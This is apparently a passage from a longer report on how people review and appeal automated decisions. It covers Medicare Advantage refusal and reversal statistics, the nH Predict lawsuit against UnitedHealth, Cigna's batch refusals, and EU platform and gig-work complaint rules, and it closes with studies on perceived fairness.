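These figures cover all refusals, whether a doctor, a nurse or a program influenced the outcome most. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approved or refused using technology such as AI. Until insurers report this, nobody outside the companies can calculate a separate reversal rate for algorithmic refusals.

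KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of non-urgent requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The refusal rate is higher than the 2024 figure, but KFF calculated the two rates differently, so the gap does not show that refusals rose by half in a year. For 2024 it counted requests. For 2025 most insurers published only percentages, so it averaged those and gave more weight to insurers with more members.

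The average refusal rate depends on whether insurers are weighted by members or by requests. In 2024, UnitedHealth and Elevance, two large insurers, handled 1.0 and 3.0 requests per member and refused 12.8% and 4.2% of them, respectively. If the two had equal numbers of members, weighting by members would give an average refusal rate of 8.5%, while weighting by requests would give about 6.4%.

Insurers also reverse refusals for reasons other than their own mistakes. A doctor may forget to attach a scan, receive a refusal, then send the scan and win the appeal. The refusal was reasonable given the documents the insurer had, but the case still counts as a reversal.

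Reversal rates may also depend on the next stage of the appeal. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The other two types of insurance that KFF examined lack this automatic step and had lower reversal rates, at 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers may review a file more carefully when an outsider will see it next. They may also reverse a refusal to protect their public star ratings. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, a plan's rating falls when it loses at the independent stage. In that case, the high reversal rate would partly reflect how much insurers want to avoid independent review.

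### Nursing care after hospital

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) looked more closely at requests to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after an illness or operation. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, covers the decisions 19 insurers made in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals.

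Of every 1,000 refusals, insurers reversed 171 on appeal and upheld nine, and nobody challenged the other 820. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't. But if even a quarter of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, those 205 would outnumber the 171 that insurers reversed. The inspector general concluded that insurers had refused some patients care they medically needed, and was also concerned about the refusals that nobody appealed.

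The appeals took six days on average and 17% took ten days or more, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, which cites the inspector general. LeadingAge represents care providers, so it has an interest in easier approvals. Patients who are well enough to leave hospital but too weak to go home have to spend those days in a hospital bed or somewhere unsuitable. Six days is a long wait for them, though it would be quick for a dispute about a benefit overpayment.

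Even a fast appeal can come too late. Darlene Buckner, one of the patients suing UnitedHealth, left hospital in November 2023 after open-heart surgery. By her account, the insurer had refused to pay for rehabilitation or a nursing facility. A hospital case worker appealed on the day Buckner left. The appeal succeeded the next day, but because she had already gone home, she needed a new referral from her own doctor and did not enter the nursing facility until four days later. Eight days after that, she was back in hospital. She says the delay made her condition worse, a claim no court has yet tested.

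### The dispute over nH Predict

The contractor naviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth Group, handled half of the nursing-facility requests that HHS OIG examined. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* puts UnitedHealth's own reversal rate at 99.7%.

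naviHealth developed a program called nH Predict, which compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of six million earlier patients. It then estimates how long the patient will need care and when she should leave. Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth over the program in Minnesota in 2023.

Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used the estimate to decide when to stop paying, regardless of what the patient's doctor advised. It cites reporting by the news outlet STAT that managers set staff a target of keeping nursing stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed those who departed from the program. If this is true, the program's output was formally a recommendation, but staff had little freedom to reject it.

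UnitedHealth says in the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing by the two sides, that physician medical directors made the decisions the patients complain about. Its subsidiary Optum told the trade publication Becker's that the tool is a guide for families and care providers and is not used to decide coverage, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

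Both accounts could be partly right. A doctor may have signed every refusal while a target made it risky for him, or for the nurse who prepared the file, to approve a longer stay. To find out, the court would need to see how the company evaluated its staff. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a March ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, requires UnitedHealth to hand over evaluation records for care coordinators and medical directors. The company must also produce documents on how the tool works, whether it was designed to replace doctors' judgement, and what the internal AI Review Board said about it. UnitedHealth can withhold the source code, data and rules.

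#### The numbers in the complaint

The patients allege in their complaint that UnitedHealth knows nH Predict has a 90% error rate. This figure is the share of refusals they believe were reversed on appeal, not the share that were wrong. They offer it only "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party suspects but can't yet prove.

Their claim that only about 0.2% of patients appeal is even weaker, because it comes from a study of marketplace plans, which cover mostly younger people under different rules. In Medicare Advantage as a whole the rate was 11.5%, and for nursing-facility admissions it was 18%. A weaker version of the patients' argument still holds, since an insurer that expects four in five refusals to go unchallenged still saves money on incorrect refusals.

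The court's order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and its program, nH Predict, in 2019. Because UnitedHealth introduced both together, the increase could have come from naviHealth's staff, instructions or software.

Other evidence suggests that the software isn't the only cause. naviHealth's highest refusal rates were for inpatient rehabilitation (68% of requests) and long-term acute care hospitals (73%), according to Becker's. A company employee has declared to the court that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either service, and the patients offered no evidence against this. Across the industry, insurers reversed a far smaller share of appealed refusals for these services, 43% for rehabilitation and 36% for long-term hospitals, according to the American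 Hospital Association (AHA). Because these services cost more and suit fewer patients, the comparison doesn't rule out that the program caused wrong refusals in nursing facilities, but it does show that a company can refuse most requests without it.

The inspector general's figures are also limited as evidence about nH Predict because they concern whether patients could enter a nursing facility, while much of the lawsuit is about when the insurer stopped paying for patients already there.

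#### Winning and losing again

An appeal against an insurer's decision to stop paying for a nursing stay covers only a particular end date. Glennette Kell entered a nursing facility in August 2023 with pins in her leg, unable to walk. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth told her on 14 September that it would stop paying on the 16th. She appealed to an independent reviewer and won on the 27th, but UnitedHealth had sent a second letter the day before, ending her coverage for the period that followed. She appealed again and lost, although her leg was still immobilised, and paid about $10,000 herself.

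A new refusal can be legitimate, because patients recover and an insurer is entitled to check whether someone still needs nursing. But if the insurer can issue one every fortnight, the patient must win every appeal to stay covered. Gene Lokken's family lost their appeals and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for about a year.

The independent reviewer can restore one patient's benefits but can't order the insurer to use its software differently. The patients need the lawsuit for that, and it is slow. The judge dismissed several of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the patients argue that UnitedHealth broke a promise in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. In May 2026 the court postponed the deadlines for evidence (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*), and in August UnitedHealth asked to add another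 defence, based on a doctrine that limits lawsuits over officially filed rates (*Defendants' Motion to Amend*). Under the earlier timetable, the case would not have been ready for trial before September 2027, more than five years after the insurer stopped paying for Lokken's care.

### What a human reviewer has to do

Federal rules already require a doctor or another health professional with suitable expertise to review a request before a Medicare Advantage insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. If the patient appeals, a doctor who took no part in the first decision must reconsider it. The insurer must base its decision on the patient's own history, her doctor's recommendations and her clinical notes. In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare said in guidance that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but can't end the care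 on the prediction alone and must first look at her condition.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, sets similar conditions for insurers that the state regulates. Only a licensed doctor or health professional who is competent in the clinical issue, not software, may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must first consider the patient's records and circumstances. Any algorithm must use the individual's information and can't rely only on group data. The law would be of little use to Kell or Lokken even if they had lived in California, because federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage.

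Neither set of rules specifies how long a review should take. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims in which the test did not match a list of approved diagnoses, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine tests and did not keep anyone from treatment, because it took place after the patient had been treated. Unlike in the nursing cases, a wrong refusal here leaves the patient with a bill rather than without care. But nobody can consider a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures added nothing to the software's check.

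Cigna's patients are suing too, and in October 2026 they asked a California court to let them represent a class of three million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). They argue that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case. That is reasonable for small bills, since few people would hire a lawyer over the price of a blood test.

### Complaints about online platforms

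A large platform may remove millions of posts a week, too many for staff to read beforehand, so platforms often act first and have a person review the decision later. The EU's Digital Services Act allows for this by putting most of its safeguards after enforcement.

When a platform removes a post, makes it harder to find or suspends an account, it has to send the user a *statement of reasons*. The statement gives the facts behind the decision, the law or platform rule it was based on, whether software was involved, and how to object. The user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Even if software removed the post without human involvement, the platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise complaint handling. Small platforms are exempt from the complaint rules.

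A user who is still unhappy can take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. The platform normally pays the fees, and the user pays little or nothing. The body's ruling is not binding. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but if it still leaves the post down, the user would have to go to court.

The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million decisions through the internal stage since 2024, and that platforms had reversed nearly 50 million of them, or 30%. The outside bodies handle far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

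The higher rate doesn't show that outside reviewers are more generous. Clicking "appeal" takes a few seconds, so internal complaints include many hopeless ones, while people who go to an outside body have usually thought about their case. Both figures also mix decisions by software with decisions by people.

Outside bodies sometimes reverse a platform's decision without judging the post. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, reported in 2025 that it had decided more than three-quarters of its first roughly 1,500 disputes in the user's favour. That share included default rulings, which it makes when a platform doesn't send it the content. Default rulings protect users when a platform won't cooperate, but they don't show whether the platform applied its rule correctly. Because the rulings don't bind the platform, neither the 52% nor the three-quarters measures how many posts were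 restored.

A ruling that takes ninety days can come too late to help an online seller. Suppose software suspends a small candle shop's Instagram account on 20 November for supposedly selling counterfeits. If an outside body rules for the shop in mid-February, the owner may get the account back, but she has missed the Christmas sales. The act does not make the platform restore the account while it considers the complaint, which is defensible because a real counterfeiter would also complain in order to keep selling. A platform could distinguish honest sellers from counterfeiters by keeping the account open but holding the payments, at least for sellers with a long clean record.

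Complaints can lead to better software if someone treats them as evidence about the rule. In 2020 Instagram's automated system removed a Brazilian woman's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because the pictures showed nipples, even though the rules allowed them for that purpose. Her case reached the Oversight Board, which Instagram's owner, Meta, set up to review its moderation, and Meta restored the post. The board recommended that Meta get better at detecting text in images, and Meta later changed its system to send more posts of this type to a person instead of deleting them. Under the Digital Services Act, outside bodies rule on individual disputes, and the act's complaint rules don't require platforms to look for other users with the same problem.

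### Suspended drivers and couriers

A driver whose account is suspended gets no work from that company until someone lifts the suspension. The EU's Platform Work Directive therefore requires human involvement both before and after enforcement. Any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account must be made by a person. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and name someone with whom the worker can discuss it. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply with proper reasons within two weeks.

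The directive also goes further than the other two sets of rules when the worker is right. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, pay adequate compensation. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions in future, which can include changing the system or no longer using it. So if software suspends a courier for fraud because his phone lost its signal in a tunnel, the platform must both restore his account and take steps to stop the software from treating a lost signal as fraud.

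A courier who earns €600 a week still loses €1,200 if the platform takes the full two weeks. It is unclear whether he gets that money back, because the directive mentions compensation for decisions that the platform can't correct, and restoring the account might count as correcting the decision.

Human review before a suspension can also be a formality. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of several drivers for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring that the people who oversee the system have the training and authority to override it, and by protecting them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. The nurses and doctors in the UnitedHealth case allegedly lacked that protection.

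Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these duties into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, a driver generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. He would have to rely on the GDPR, under which the Dutch regulator fined Uber. Its rules on automated decisions cover only those made without meaningful human involvement.

Australia gives an outside tribunal more power. Since February 2025, many gig workers there have been able to ask the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, to rule that a deactivation was unfair. The commission can order the platform to restore the account and make up lost pay. The worker normally has to apply within 21 days and must have worked through the platform regularly for at least six months.

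Platforms rarely publish how many suspended drivers get their accounts back, so there is no counterpart to the Medicare figures. Uber's count of drivers it deactivated for low ratings, for example, doesn't include reinstatements. Even a reinstatement rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose a platform suspends 1,000 drivers and reinstates 400. Of those 400, 300 had let their insurance expire and returned after renewing it, so the platform was right to suspend them. The other 100 lost income through no fault of their own because software failed to recognise their faces. Some of the 600 who never came back may have been wrongly suspended too, and switched to a rival app. A useful count would give the reason for each suspension, its length, and whether the platform concluded that it had made a mistake.

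### Whether people see the decisions as fairer

Appeals may have value beyond correcting errors if people who can object are more willing to accept a result they dislike. Experiments give mixed support for this.

Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to judge an algorithm's decision on a loan application. They varied whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the algorithm and whether the applicant could contest the result. People rated the procedure fairer when the applicant could contest the decision, and felt better informed when there was an explanation. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. This would suggest that the benefits agency does more for the cleaner's sense of fairness by telling her how to appeal than by telling her that an official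 approved the deduction.

People seem to care about human involvement once there is an appeal. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues had participants choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. These preferences can conflict, because a person who listens to the applicant takes longer to review a decision than software does.

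*"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested several appeal designs in a large online experiment on social media moderation. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made participants see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, and none made them feel more in control. Many participants used their written appeals to object to the platform's inconsistency, the use of automation or moderation in general, as well as to the decision itself. An appeal limited to whether one post broke one rule cannot address those broader complaints.

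The loan and moderation results may differ because people expect a bank to follow its procedure but doubt that a social media company will. The studies also used different designs and measures, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

None of the three studies measured whether appeals made decisions more accurate, and perceived fairness and accuracy can move in opposite directions. If a friendly official at the benefits agency phoned everyone who appealed, listened for twenty minutes and then upheld the deduction without opening the payslips, recipients might well rate this as fairer than a form letter, but they would not get their money back. Repaying everyone who had two paydays in March would correct far more errors without giving anyone a hearing.

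Participants in Lyons's study also gave the likelihood of a favourable result as one reason for calling a review fair. An insurer that reverses 95% of appealed refusals could therefore score well on fairness in a survey of people who appealed. To find out whether the procedure itself seemed fair, the insurer would have to compare people who got the same result, and include some of the 82% who never appealed.
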